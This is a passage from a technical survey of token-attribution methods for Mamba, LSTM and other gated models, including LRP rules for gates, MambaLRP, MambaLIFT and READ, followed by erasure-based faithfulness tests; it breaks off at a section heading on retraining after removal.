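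Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, apply SiLU to each share separately anyway and accept the error. Their method, LaTIM, works on both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. For each layer it does the following:

1. Run the model on the text and keep the gates, write vectors and readout vectors.
2. For each token $j$, compute its share of the convolution's output at every position the convolution carries it to, and apply SiLU to each share.
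3. Multiply each share by the implicit-attention entry that links its position to the output position $i$, and add up the results. Where the layer also passes its input straight to the output, include that part.
4. Multiply by the output gate at $i$, then by the normalization scale if the model is Mamba-2, and apply the layer's output matrix. The result is a vector $T_i(x_j)$, the contribution of token $j$ to the layer's output at $i$.
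5. Turn the vector into a score.

LaTIM offers several ways to turn $T_i(x_j)$ into a score. The simplest is to take its length. Lengths have no sign, so two large contributions that cancel each other both get high scores, and the scores don't sum to a meaningful total, even though the vectors do. ALTI measures how much smaller the layer's output becomes when $T_i(x_j)$ is subtracted, and sets negative results to zero. ALTI-Logit measures how far the contribution points towards the predicted word and traces it back through the lower layers. On a string-copying task, all three matched the expected pattern better than the original implicit attention did.

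Pitorro and Treviso measured the SiLU error as the average difference between a layer's real output and the sum of its parts. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, the error was 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. Replacing SiLU with polynomial approximations made the error larger.

They then eliminated the decomposition error by continuing the model's training while gradually phasing out the SiLU after the convolution, so that the shares add up. Translation quality barely changed, with the COMET score falling from 83.4 to 83.3. This is encouraging for anyone about to train a model they want to explain, but less useful for explaining a model already in use, because the exact scores describe the retrained model.

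The formula of Zimerman and colleagues suggests holding the sigmoid fixed, which avoids both the error and the retraining. In the example above, the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the two tokens get 1 and −1, which correctly add up to 0. But the sigmoid depends on both tokens, so holding it fixed makes it one more gate for which no token gets credit.

Newer layers have the same complications. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), the queries, keys and values pass through a short convolution and SiLU before the recurrence, and the output goes through a normalization and a gate. Because the convolution also mixes neighbouring tokens into the keys, a token can change where its neighbour's value is stored, and no split of the values will show this.

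### From the state to the prediction: READ

A prediction depends on all the layers, and a normalization usually comes between them and the prediction. LaTIM handles normalization inside a layer as Zimerman and colleagues do, by holding its scale fixed. This keeps the sum of the contributions exact but can credit a token that made no difference. Suppose the vector before a normalization is (3, 4) and a token adds another (3, 4). The normalization scales the sum, (6, 8), to length one, giving (0.6, 0.8). The result would be the same without the token, but holding the scale fixed gives the token half the credit for it.

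*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribution method for video classifiers that deals with this problem. It uses VideoMamba, which cuts a video into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra class token collects information for the classifier. Each block scans the sequence in both directions, and the backward scan reaches the class token last. By then the scan has covered the whole video, so READ unrolls the recurrence at that point.

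The next step is to project each patch's contribution onto a direction that stands for the predicted class. The obvious choice is the classifier's own weight vector for the class, $w$. But the classifier sees the residual stream $r$ only after normalization, so up to a constant its score is

$$F(r) = \sqrt{D}\;\frac{w^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. Making $r$ longer without turning it leaves $F$ unchanged. The gradient of $F$ reflects this, because it drops the part of $w$ that points along $r$. That part is 32–44% of the length of $w$ over the scores that Trędowicz and colleagues observed, so using $w$ itself would give a lot of credit for contributions that only stretch the stream.

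A single gradient is not accurate enough either, because it describes very small changes and the blocks make large ones. The median block moves the stream by 23.8% of its length, and the first block by 97%. READ therefore averages the gradient over the step that each block takes. If block $\ell$ adds $m^{(\ell)}$ to the stream, the direction for that block is

$$g^{(\ell)} = \int_0^1 \nabla F\!\left(r^{(\ell-1)} + s\, m^{(\ell)}\right) ds$$

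Multiplying this direction by $m^{(\ell)}$ gives exactly the change the block made to $F$. Integrated Gradients uses the same averaging but starts from a chosen reference input, whereas READ follows the steps the model took. The block totals add up to the full change in $F$, typically to within one part in a million.

The complete method needs one forward pass:

1. In each block, compute every patch position's term in the unrolled state at the class token.
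2. Multiply the terms by the readout vector, the output gate and the output matrix, and project the result onto $g^{(\ell)}$. This gives a signed score for each position and channel.
3. Keep the 96 channels with the largest weights.
4. Move some of each position's credit to earlier positions, in proportion to the size of the convolution's weights.
5. Add up the scores over channels and blocks, and shrink the total for any patch on which they disagree.

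Only the first two steps belong to the decomposition, and the rest are corrections that improve the heat map. For example, READ uses the absolute values of the convolution weights. An exact treatment would keep their signs, but when Trędowicz and colleagues tried this, the maps became worse than random ones. READ also drops channels and shrinks some scores, so the final map does not add up to the class score.

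READ is also inexact between blocks. In block 20, the vector at patch 500 already contains information from much of the video, but READ attributes all of it to patch 500 and its near neighbours. It does not account for how an early change to the class token affects later blocks. Trędowicz and colleagues describe the result as a first-order estimate, and they tested it only on VideoMamba classifiers. READ also holds the output gate fixed, even though transplanting that gate from one video to another usually transfers the predicted class too.

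Other methods do follow the mixing between layers. Ali and colleagues average the implicit-attention matrices over all channels in a layer, add an identity matrix for the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers. Averaging lets positive and negative entries cancel and ignores how much each channel matters to the output. ALTI-Logit converts each layer's contributions into shares that add up to one, then multiplies the shares across layers.

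In principle, a purely recurrent Mamba-1 model could be split exactly into contributions from its input embeddings, apart from bias terms. Fixing every gate, sigmoid and normalization scale in every layer at its actual value would make the whole model linear in the embeddings. But those quantities contain all of the model's nonlinear computation, and the split would ignore how each token affects them. In the A R B example, the split misses the most influential token with only one gate, and a 48-layer model has far more gates.

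### What the full matrix costs

Recurrent models are attractive for long inputs because their memory use does not grow with the square of the input length, but the size of an implicit-attention matrix does. VideoMamba processes a 16-frame video as 3,137 tokens. Its middle-sized version has 768 inner channels and two scan directions, and Trędowicz and colleagues calculate that the matrices would take 56 GB for one block and 1.3 TB for the whole model. Doubling the number of frames roughly quadruples both figures. For a text of 100,000 tokens, one channel's matrix stored in full at the same precision would take 40 GB.

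READ avoids this because it needs only one row of each matrix, the row for the class token. It can also discard each block's data before moving on to the next. On the largest VideoMamba, this version used 0.06 GB more memory than an ordinary forward pass and took 209 milliseconds per video instead of 37. Keeping all the blocks in memory reduced the time to 162 milliseconds but needed about 3.5 GB more than the forward pass.

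READ achieves this saving partly by not tracing how lower blocks mixed the patches. Tracing this requires either the other rows of the matrices or a backward pass, which usually means storing data from every block. READ's advantage is mainly in memory. An optimized version of MambaLRP, a relevance propagation method for Mamba, took 180 milliseconds on the same model, close to READ's time, but needed about 7 GB of extra memory.

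### Why an LSTM does not split as cleanly

The LSTM's update can be unrolled as well. With its gates held fixed,

$$h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \left(f_T \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1}\right) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

and the sum is exact. The readout applies a tanh to the state, which can be written as a fixed multiplier in the same way as SiLU.

However, the content $g_j$ also depends on the layer's previous output $y_{j-1}$, so only part of the term for step $j$ comes from token $j$. When an LSTM reads "not good", it may write something negative at "good" because its output at "not" influenced the content. The unrolled sum would attribute this write entirely to "good". A correct attribution must split $g_j$ between the token and $y_{j-1}$, then split $y_{j-1}$ in turn, and so on back to the start of the text.

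What a Mamba layer writes to its state at position $j$ depends only on its inputs at the few positions that the convolution covers. In upper layers, these inputs carry information from earlier tokens through the outputs of the layers below, so the writes depend on those tokens too. The number of layers limits how many times earlier tokens can influence later writes in this way, while in an LSTM the state influences the next write at every token.

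*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) provides some indirect evidence that trained LSTMs also behave less like attention. The paper gives parameter settings under which a gated recurrent network computes exactly what a linear attention layer does, though for an LSTM these settings have to be very specific. After training, linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates behaved like attention layers, but LSTMs did not. The experiments did not test attributions, but they give a reason to expect that a matrix of token-to-token weights will describe a trained Mamba layer better than a trained LSTM.

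## Dividing credit between gates and content

The fixed-gate decomposition treats every gate as a constant, so the content that passes through a gate gets all the credit. Other methods give the gate a share. Suppose a gate $a$ multiplies a piece of content $s$:

$$p = a\,s$$

As with "New" and "York", removing either factor removes all of $p$, and the multiplication itself doesn't determine how complete scores should divide it.

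Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best-known method of backward relevance propagation, passes a quantity called relevance back through the layers. If a unit's value of 10 is the sum of 6 and 4, the inputs that supplied them get 60% and 40% of the unit's relevance. Each layer should pass on exactly as much relevance as it received, a property called conservation. Sarpong and Commey show that conservation in every layer guarantees that the final scores add up to the output. The rule for sums doesn't cover products, such as a gate multiplied by content, so LRP for recurrent networks needs an explicit rule for dividing relevance between the two.

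### Three rules for one product

In an LSTM, the gate is a sigmoid of one weighted sum, $z_a$, and the new content is a tanh of another, $z_s$. Let $z_a = 2.20$ and $z_s = 1.10$. The gate is then 0.9, the content is 0.8 and their product is 0.72. If the relevance $R_p$ that reaches the product is also 0.72, three of the rules in use divide it as follows:

| Rule | Gate's share | Content's share | Gate in the example | Content in the example |
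|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the content (LRP-all) | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 | 0.72 |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | $\frac{z_a}{z_a+z_s}R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_a+z_s}R_p$ | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Equal halves (LRP-half) | $\frac12 R_p$ | $\frac12 R_p$ | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Every row adds up to 0.72, but the gate's share ranges from nothing to two thirds.

The proportional rule divides credit as the rule for sums does, in proportion to the values before the sigmoid and tanh. The result can be badly wrong when those values have opposite signs. For example, if $z_s$ is −1.10, the content is −0.8, and a gate of 0.9 makes the product −0.72. The rule then gives the gate −1.44 and the content +0.72, although the content made the product negative. A variant, LRP-abs, avoids this by using absolute values. Splitting the credit into equal halves has a simpler rationale, since the product depends on both factors.

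*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving all the credit to the content, because the gate already had its effect when the model ran. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance and the content gets little credit.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) adds a mathematical argument for giving all the credit to the content. A sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, so the product is zero only where the content is zero. The nearest such point keeps the gate at its actual value and sets the content to zero. Only the content changes between that point and the actual input, so it gets all the credit. The argument is exact if the content does not pass through a tanh, and approximate otherwise. It also depends on choosing a starting point where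 the gate is already at its actual value.

When LRP-all is applied at every step, a token's score is the value it wrote multiplied by all the later forget gates. If the content depends only on the current token, these scores are the fixed-gate scores, computed backwards from the output.

In a real LSTM, the content also depends on earlier outputs, so a word that modifies other words can still receive credit. When Arras and colleagues explained the class "very negative" in their 2017 experiments, "not" received a negative score before "horrible" and a positive score before "good".

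The 2019 paper compared the rules by removing up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, in order of their scores. LRP-all was among the best methods at finding the words that supported a correct classification. The proportional, absolute and equal-halves rules did little better than random deletion. LRP-all also did better than these rules on an arithmetic task with a known answer. The equal-halves rule probably failed partly because it gives half of the remaining relevance to each forget gate, which leaves less than 0.1% on the content's path after ten steps.

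But Arras and colleagues also built a task on which LRP-all fails. They trained an LSTM to predict an agent's final reward from its sequence of moves. The agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count towards the reward only after it has picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag event and used it to open the input gate for later coins. LRP-all gave credit to the coins and none to the moneybag. The proportional and equal-halves rules gave credit to the moneybag and the moves that led to it, although a little relevance remained in the memory cell.

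LRP-all therefore works when gates mainly control how much content gets through, but fails when a gate itself carries the information that matters. Nobody can tell from the architecture alone how a trained network uses its gates.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, introduced in *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018), traces both factors of a product back to words, then uses this to assign the product to words rather than divide it between the factors. For a chosen word or phrase, it carries two running totals through the LSTM, one for what comes from the phrase alone and one for everything else.

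At each step the method splits every gate into additive parts: one from the phrase, one from other words and one from the bias, a constant that the model learned. Because sigmoid and tanh are nonlinear, like SiLU, the method measures how much each part changes the result when it is added, and averages over the possible orders. For two parts inside a tanh, the first gets

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

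The method then expands the product of gate and content. Suppose the gate of 0.9 consists of 0.5 from its bias, 0.2 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words, and the content of 0.8 consists of 0.6 from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. Terms with only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, count towards the phrase, which gets $(0.5 + 0.2) \times 0.6 = 0.42$. Any term with another word goes to the remainder, which gets 0.30.

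For any one phrase, the two totals add up to the output exactly, but the scores of separate words need not. In the same example, the other words score $(0.5 + 0.2) \times 0.2 = 0.14$. Adding the phrase's 0.42 gives 0.56, which is 0.16 less than the output. The difference comes from terms that combine the phrase with the other words, which neither score includes. Leaving these terms out avoids dividing them arbitrarily, but it means that a heat map of single words does not show the effect of one word on another. To see that effect, a user has to score the words together as a phrase.

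In the restaurant-review phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also compared word scores with the coefficients of a separate, simpler classifier. On film reviews, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and at most 0.51 for the other methods. Both results are better evidence that the scores are plausible than that they are faithful to the model.

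The method also leaves the output gate whole and multiplies both totals by it. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting this gate like the others didn't improve the results.

### MambaLRP and the argument from conservation

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used conservation to design their rules. They started with gradient times input, a basic form of LRP, then found three places in a Mamba block where relevance is not conserved and fixed each one.

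Gradient times input counts the change in SiLU's sigmoid as extra relevance, so MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant, as the formula of Zimerman and colleagues does. MambaLRP also treats the recurrence's gates, write vectors and readout vectors as constants, because they all depend on the input and this dependence creates extra relevance too.

The output gate needs a different fix. Once the other parts are constant, the recurrence's output and the gate both grow in proportion to the input, so their product grows with its square. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the output is 9 and the gradient is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the output. MambaLRP halves this result, which gives half the relevance to the gate and half to the recurrence's output.

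A single Mamba block therefore gets two rules. Gates inside the recurrence receive no credit, and the output gate receives half. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues considered treating the output gate as a constant, which would also restore conservation. They chose halving because it stays closer to the direction of the gradient.

The same choice arises in attention layers, so it comes up twice in a hybrid model. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes relevance rules for transformers that hold the attention weights fixed and credit only the values. Another method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the comparison of queries and keys that produced the weights.

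The argument for MambaLRP is that if a rule creates or destroys relevance, some features get more or less than the model's computation justifies, so restoring conservation should make the scores faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that some papers even use "completeness" as a synonym for faithfulness.

This can't be right in general. If each of the $T$ tokens gets the score $F(x)/T$, the scores sum exactly to $F(x)$ for any model and any text, but they don't indicate which tokens the model used.

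The argument might still hold for reasonable rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested theirs by replacing parts of the input, either starting with the most relevant or starting with the least relevant, and measuring the gap between the two effects. A larger gap is better. They ran the test on film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset and on ImageNet photographs:

| Version of MambaLRP | Conserves relevance at the repaired parts | SST-2 | ImageNet |
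|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | Yes | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No repair for SiLU | No | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No repair for the output gate | No | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate treated as a constant | Yes | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No repair for the recurrence | No | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Looking for violations of conservation was a good way to find problems, since each repair helped, and the one for the recurrence helped a great deal. But conservation was not enough to choose the right repair, because treating the output gate as a constant conserves relevance and still did worse than leaving the gate's relevance doubled.

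### MambaLIFT's symmetric split

Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, extend an older method called DeepLIFT, which explains the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a reference. The factors of a product then have two values each, and the change in the product is

$$\Delta(as) = s^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta s + \Delta a\,\Delta s$$

where $a^0$ and $s^0$ are the reference values. The first term is due to the gate alone and the second to the content alone. The third exists only because both changed, and the symmetric rule gives each factor half:

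$$R_a = s^0\,\Delta a + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta s, \qquad R_s = a^0\,\Delta s + \tfrac12\,\Delta a\,\Delta s$$

The choice of reference determines how credit is divided between the gate and the content. Suppose the gate in the earlier example is 0.5 at the reference and the content is 0. The gate changes by 0.4 and the content by 0.8, so the gate gets 0.16 and the content 0.56. If the reference gate is 0.9 and the reference content is still 0, the gate gets nothing and the content gets 0.72, as under LRP-all. If the reference gate is 0.5 and the reference content is 0.8, only the gate changes, and it gets the full difference of 0.32.

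For a single product, this is the Shapley split, which divided the lost credit equally between A and R in the A R B example. The write in a Mamba layer is the product of the step size, the write vector and the incoming content. MambaLIFT gives each factor the change it causes alone, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, and a third of the three-way interaction. To carry credit back through the state, it multiplies the credit by the midpoint between the reference gate and the actual gate. Kakati and Puhan point out that the method as a whole is not a Shapley attribution, because it applies the split to one product at a time.

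They tested it on a small and a larger version (VMamba-T and VMamba-B) of VMamba, an image classifier that scans each picture in four directions. They used 2,000 ImageNet images, half to choose the settings and half for the final test. The standard reference is a set of four random-noise images, and they average the resulting explanations. The scores are for pixels rather than words. These VMamba models also have no output gate, so the results don't show how the symmetric rule would divide credit at one.

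MambaLIFT's scores conserve relevance almost perfectly. Kakati and Puhan compared the total of the scores with the model's actual change in output at 138 points inside the small model and 194 inside the large one. The median relative difference was 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the small model and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the large one, which is about the rounding error of the model's arithmetic.

### Complete scores, different maps

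With conservation settled, Kakati and Puhan could change one rule at a time and see whether the map stayed the same. They did this on VMamba-T with the 1,000 images reserved for choosing settings:

| Change to the rule | Scores add up | Rank correlation with the standard map |
|---|---|---|
| Split the three-factor write in nested pairs | Yes | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| Change the three factors one after another | Yes | 0.83 to 0.85 |
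| Carry credit through the state with the actual gate | Yes | 0.94 |
| Carry credit through the state with the reference gate | Yes | 0.54 |
| Ignore all interactions in the write | No | 0.15 |

When the factors change one after another, the last to change gets the credit for their interactions. The maps correlate at 0.83 to 0.85 and look broadly alike, but their sets of most relevant pixels overlap by only a little over 60%. The rule for carrying credit through the state matters more. Using the actual gate credits every interaction between the gate and the old state to the state, while using the reference gate credits it to the gate. Both totals are exact for the same image and reference, but the correlation with the midpoint rule falls to 0.54 when the reference gate is used.

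Changing the reference has an even larger effect. Kakati and Puhan compared seven other references with a plain image of the average colour. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for a black image to 0.39 for the average of four noise images. All the maps were complete. The totals for the black, white and noise references were within 1% of the total for the average colour, so you can't tell from the total that the map has changed.

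Some of these differences are legitimate, because each reference defines a different comparison. That explanation doesn't apply when two methods divide an interaction differently, because the input, the reference and the total are the same.

Conservation can hold even when the code is wrong. Kakati and Puhan deliberately introduced four faults. One was a wrong derivative for SiLU, used only when SiLU's input had not changed from the reference. Relevance is a multiplier times a change, so the wrong multiplier was multiplied by zero and the totals stayed correct. They exposed the fault with a different test, which checks that the multipliers approach the model's ordinary gradient (with an optional adjustment to the convolutions switched off) as the reference approaches the actual input. The faulty multipliers did not.

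### Faithfulness tests for MambaLIFT

Kakati and Puhan then used their 1,000 held-out images to run the same kind of replacement test as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. They replaced pixels with the average colour, and a larger gap is again better.

| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients, average-colour reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
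| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |

MambaLIFT ranked first in both models. Its lead over MambaLRP shrank when Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with a blurred version of the image. With blurring, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.118 in the smaller model and from −0.029 to 0.087 in the larger one, so MambaLIFT had no clear lead in the larger model.

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is also weak evidence for the symmetric treatment of gates. Both methods have an adjustable setting for convolutions that boosts contributions matching the sign of the result. On the images used for choosing settings, a small boost raised MambaLIFT's score from 2.79 to 4.10 and MambaLRP's from 1.89 to 3.79. These gains are several times the gap between the two methods. With the average-colour reference, MambaLIFT's best score was 3.83, compared with 3.85 for MambaLRP, so MambaLIFT's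 advantage after tuning depends on the noise references as well as on the gates. MambaLIFT also takes 8.7 seconds per image on the smaller model, compared with 0.06 for MambaLRP, partly because it uses more precise arithmetic.

MambaLRP's result is evidence against the argument from conservation. The sum of its scores differed from the output by a median of 31% in the smaller model and 19% in the larger one, because VMamba has many constant terms that absorb relevance. MambaLRP still did far better than Integrated Gradients, which is complete in principle.

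Nguyen (2026) found a similar mismatch in a transformer, in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so the scores don't add up to the change in output. At 200 steps, the median completeness error was 47% of that change. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the error to 17%, much as holding gates fixed restores conservation in Mamba. Even with the abrupt changes, the rankings beat random ones on 91% of outputs when Nguyen deleted tokens and on 78% when he inserted them. The completeness error correlated only weakly with success in these tests (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

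In the most direct test of MambaLIFT, Kakati and Puhan set one mechanism in one block of the smaller model to its reference value and let the rest of the model run. They then compared the drop in the output with the relevance MambaLIFT had given that mechanism.

| Mechanism | Noise references | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content written to the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
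| Whole recurrent branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Selection (step size, write and readout vectors) | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory carried from earlier steps | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The numbers are rank correlations. Relevance gives some indication of the effect of changing the content, but essentially none of the effect of changing selection or memory, the mechanisms that distinguish Mamba from simpler models.

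The results for memory in the whole model are even harder to reconcile. With noise references, MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the change in output to memory. If taken as a prediction, this means that blocking memory should lower the output. But when Kakati and Puhan blocked memory in every block, the output rose by 29% of that change.

For very small changes, relevance and interventions agreed to within about 0.1%, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the disagreement. It comes from large changes, where the mechanisms interact and later blocks respond. The interventions also have a weakness, because they combine reference values in one place with actual values everywhere else, and the model may never produce such a combination on a real image. The low correlations show that the scores don't predict the effects of these interventions, but the scores may still have divided the original difference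 correctly.

### What accounting licenses

One defense of complete scores is that they were never meant as predictions. A company may divide its rent among its departments by floor area without believing that closing one would reduce the rent. Kakati and Puhan take this view of their own method, calling completeness "an accounting property" that does not by itself establish causal validity or faithfulness.

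This aim is reasonable and has several uses. Complete scores can be added without counting anything twice, so a user can compare one paragraph with another, or one layer's mechanisms with each other. In VMamba-T, for example, the content written to the state had positive relevance in all 14 blocks, while selection had negative relevance in nine. With fixed gates, the scores have a more concrete meaning, since they measure how much of the final readout consists of what each token wrote. If a program omits a path or counts it twice, the total will usually be wrong, so checking conservation is a useful test for many bugs.

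Every such statement should include the assumptions behind it. In VMamba-T, for example, memory's share of the output was 10%, 30% or 56%, depending on the reference. Nguyen proposes that researchers always name the score they are explaining, what they hold fixed, which output they chose, how the model generated it and which features may receive credit. For a gated model, they should also name the rule for products and check whether the conclusion holds under a different rule. The ranking of VMamba-T's blocks by content relevance was nearly the same under three references, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. The correlations for selection were 0.61 to 0.80, so conclusions about selection deserve less confidence.

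When an attribution method divides credit among features, a score near zero does not show that a feature had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew this conclusion about eligibility criteria whose Shapley values were close to zero. In a gated network, the same conclusion would be wrong for the moneybag, because LRP-all gives it a score of zero even though the coins earn nothing without it.

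Under the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), scores are faithful only for a named set of interventions, and they must predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance. The model must also have been trained on inputs changed in the same way, because otherwise its response to them may mean little. Complete scores add up, but that doesn't ensure that they meet either condition.

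## How erasure and perturbation tests work

If an attribution correctly identifies the tokens a model relied on, removing those tokens should change the output more than removing others. An erasure test checks this by altering the text and running the model again. Researchers use it widely because it doesn't require correct attribution scores for comparison, but its results are easy to misread.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and removal curves

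DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later work on text uses. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, and let $R$ be the tokens with the highest attribution scores. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without those tokens and $p(R)$ is the probability when the model sees only those tokens.

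Suppose the probability is 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 without the top two tokens, and 0.80 with only those two. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the model lost much of its confidence without them. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the two tokens were nearly enough on their own to produce the original probability. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Some papers use different conventions. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, subtract the drop from one, so a higher sufficiency is better. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) defines both measures by how much of a generated text is preserved, so a lower comprehensiveness is better.

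Both measures depend on how many tokens count as the top ones. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average them over five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. A removal curve goes further and tracks the probability as the tokens disappear one by one. Here is a possible pair of curves for the example above, if the text has five tokens:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
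|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.478 |
| Least relevant first | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.713 |

When the most relevant tokens are removed first, the curve should fall quickly, leaving a small area under it. When the least relevant are removed first, the curve should stay high. The gap between the two curves' averages, 0.235 here, combines both results. The tests of MambaLRP and MambaLIFT used a similar gap. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the most relevant tokens first. This produces the same texts as removing the least relevant tokens first, but in reverse order, so the areas under those two curves are equal if both tests represent missing tokens in the same way.

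Researchers now run these tests on the prompts of large language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for example, replaces whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measures the probability of the model's output after each replacement.

### The argument from erasure

To get from a change in the output to a conclusion about faithfulness, we need three premises:

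1. Removing a token takes away that token's information and changes nothing else.
2. The model's response to the altered text shows how it used the original text.
3. Removing tokens in the order of a single ranking is enough to judge their separate effects.

All three can fail, and how much this matters depends on the model and the text.

### What else a removal changes

Deleting a word produces a new text with its own meaning. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves praise, so the deletion adds positive evidence as well as removing negative evidence.

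*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example. Two texts differ only in their last word, which is "good" in the first and "bad" in the second, and the model classifies the first as positive and the second as negative. An attribution that picks the last word is correct for both. But deleting that word makes the texts identical, so the model must give them the same prediction. If that prediction is "positive", the deletion has not changed the prediction for the first text, and the correct attribution fails the test.

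Removing text can also take away too little information, because the model may get the same information from another part of the text or from its training. *Sentence-Level Attribution* reports that removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method it tested on biographies, since the models could still write plausible text from memory. A small effect shows that the model could do without a sentence, but it may still have used the sentence when it was there.

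The tester must also choose what counts as "absent". Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a feature with a fixed value, drawing a replacement without regard to the remaining features, and drawing one that fits them. If we remove "York" from "New York" and draw a word that fits, we will often get "York" back, so the test measures only what "York" adds to its context. The two ways of drawing a replacement give the same result in general only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence aren't. In a recurrent model, removing a token also removes its effect on the gates, as with R in the A R B example.

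### Unfamiliar inputs

The best-known objection to erasure tests is that altered inputs are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Replacing the sky in a camel photograph with a single colour may drastically change the prediction, even if the classifier ignored the sky in the original, because the training data contained no pictures like the altered one.

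Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this problem arises in language models. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. For each version, they set a threshold of improbability that only 1% of the original film-review sentences exceeded. They then altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens in each sentence, chosen by attribution score, and counted the results above the threshold:

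| What happens to the top tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replacement with an unknown-word marker | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replacement with a mask marker | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| No attention to them | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Replacement with text from a language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three language models that supplied the text. The low rates for the fine-tuned model may partly reflect a detector that works badly on that model, since fine-tuning weakens a model's knowledge of ordinary language. But the rankings of attribution methods for the fine-tuned model were also similar whichever replacement Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used. For the instruction-following model, the rankings agreed well only when language models supplied the replacements.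 The objection is therefore most serious for general-purpose models, the kind most people now use.

### Reading effects from one ranking

Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word is enough for the model to call it positive. Whichever word is removed first has no effect, and removing the other causes the whole drop. If a model instead needs both "New" and "York", removing either one causes the whole drop, and removing the other then has no effect. In both cases, the drop at each step depends on which tokens have already been removed, not just on the token removed at that step.

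Tests that remove whole tokens also ignore the size of the scores. Zhao and Aletras point out that two methods with the same top tokens get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the credit to a single token and the other divides it evenly.

The cut-off can decide which method looks better. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps only a method's top tokens and compares the result with that of random sets of the same size. The method's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats. For GPT-2 on German customer feedback, gradients had a higher win rate than attention weights at the smallest cut-off, the top 10% of tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but a lower one at the largest, the top 50% (42.0% against 66.6%).

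The order of removal also affects how methods rank. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ranked eight methods on small photographs by removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first. The two rankings had a correlation of about zero. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, one came last in one order and first in the other.

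### Retraining after removal

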